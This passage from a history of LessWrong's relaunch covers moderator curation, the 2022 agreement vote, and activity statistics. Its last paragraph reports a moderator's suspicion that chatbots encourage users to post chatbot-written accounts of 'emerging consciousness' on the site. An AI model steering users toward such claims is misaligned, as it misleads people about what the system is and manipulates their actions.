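The biggest difference is that Vorobey left it to readers to decide what everyone sees, while on the new site moderators decide. The site's closest equivalent to his Main is an annual review in which users nominate and vote on posts from an earlier year.

LessWrong kept downvotes, but in June 2022 it gave comments a second score for agreement. A reader can now agree with a comment and still vote it down for being rude or useless. This would have suited the case in Vorobey's remark about Euclid, whose readers had only one vote to judge both the geometry and the manners.

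Activity recovered only in part. Ruben Bloom (2019), who worked on the site, compared old and new accounts in *Data analysis of LW*. He found that more new users were voting and reading each month than at any earlier time, but about as many were writing posts as before, and fewer were commenting. A commenter on *History of LessWrong* saw little effect from the relaunch and a slow fall in comments per post, which he considered a better sign of health than the number of posts.

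These figures don't show whether Vorobey was right. His main concern was getting people to post, and the number of new posters held steady. But the relaunch changed the software, staff and moderation at once, and left out two of the things he had asked for. Alexander, the most prominent writer who had left, kept his own site.

More recently, a LessWrong moderator reported that ten to twenty new users a day were submitting accounts of how they had discovered an emerging consciousness in a chatbot, usually in prose that a chatbot seemed to have written. The moderator suspected that chatbots were recommending that users post these accounts on LessWrong.
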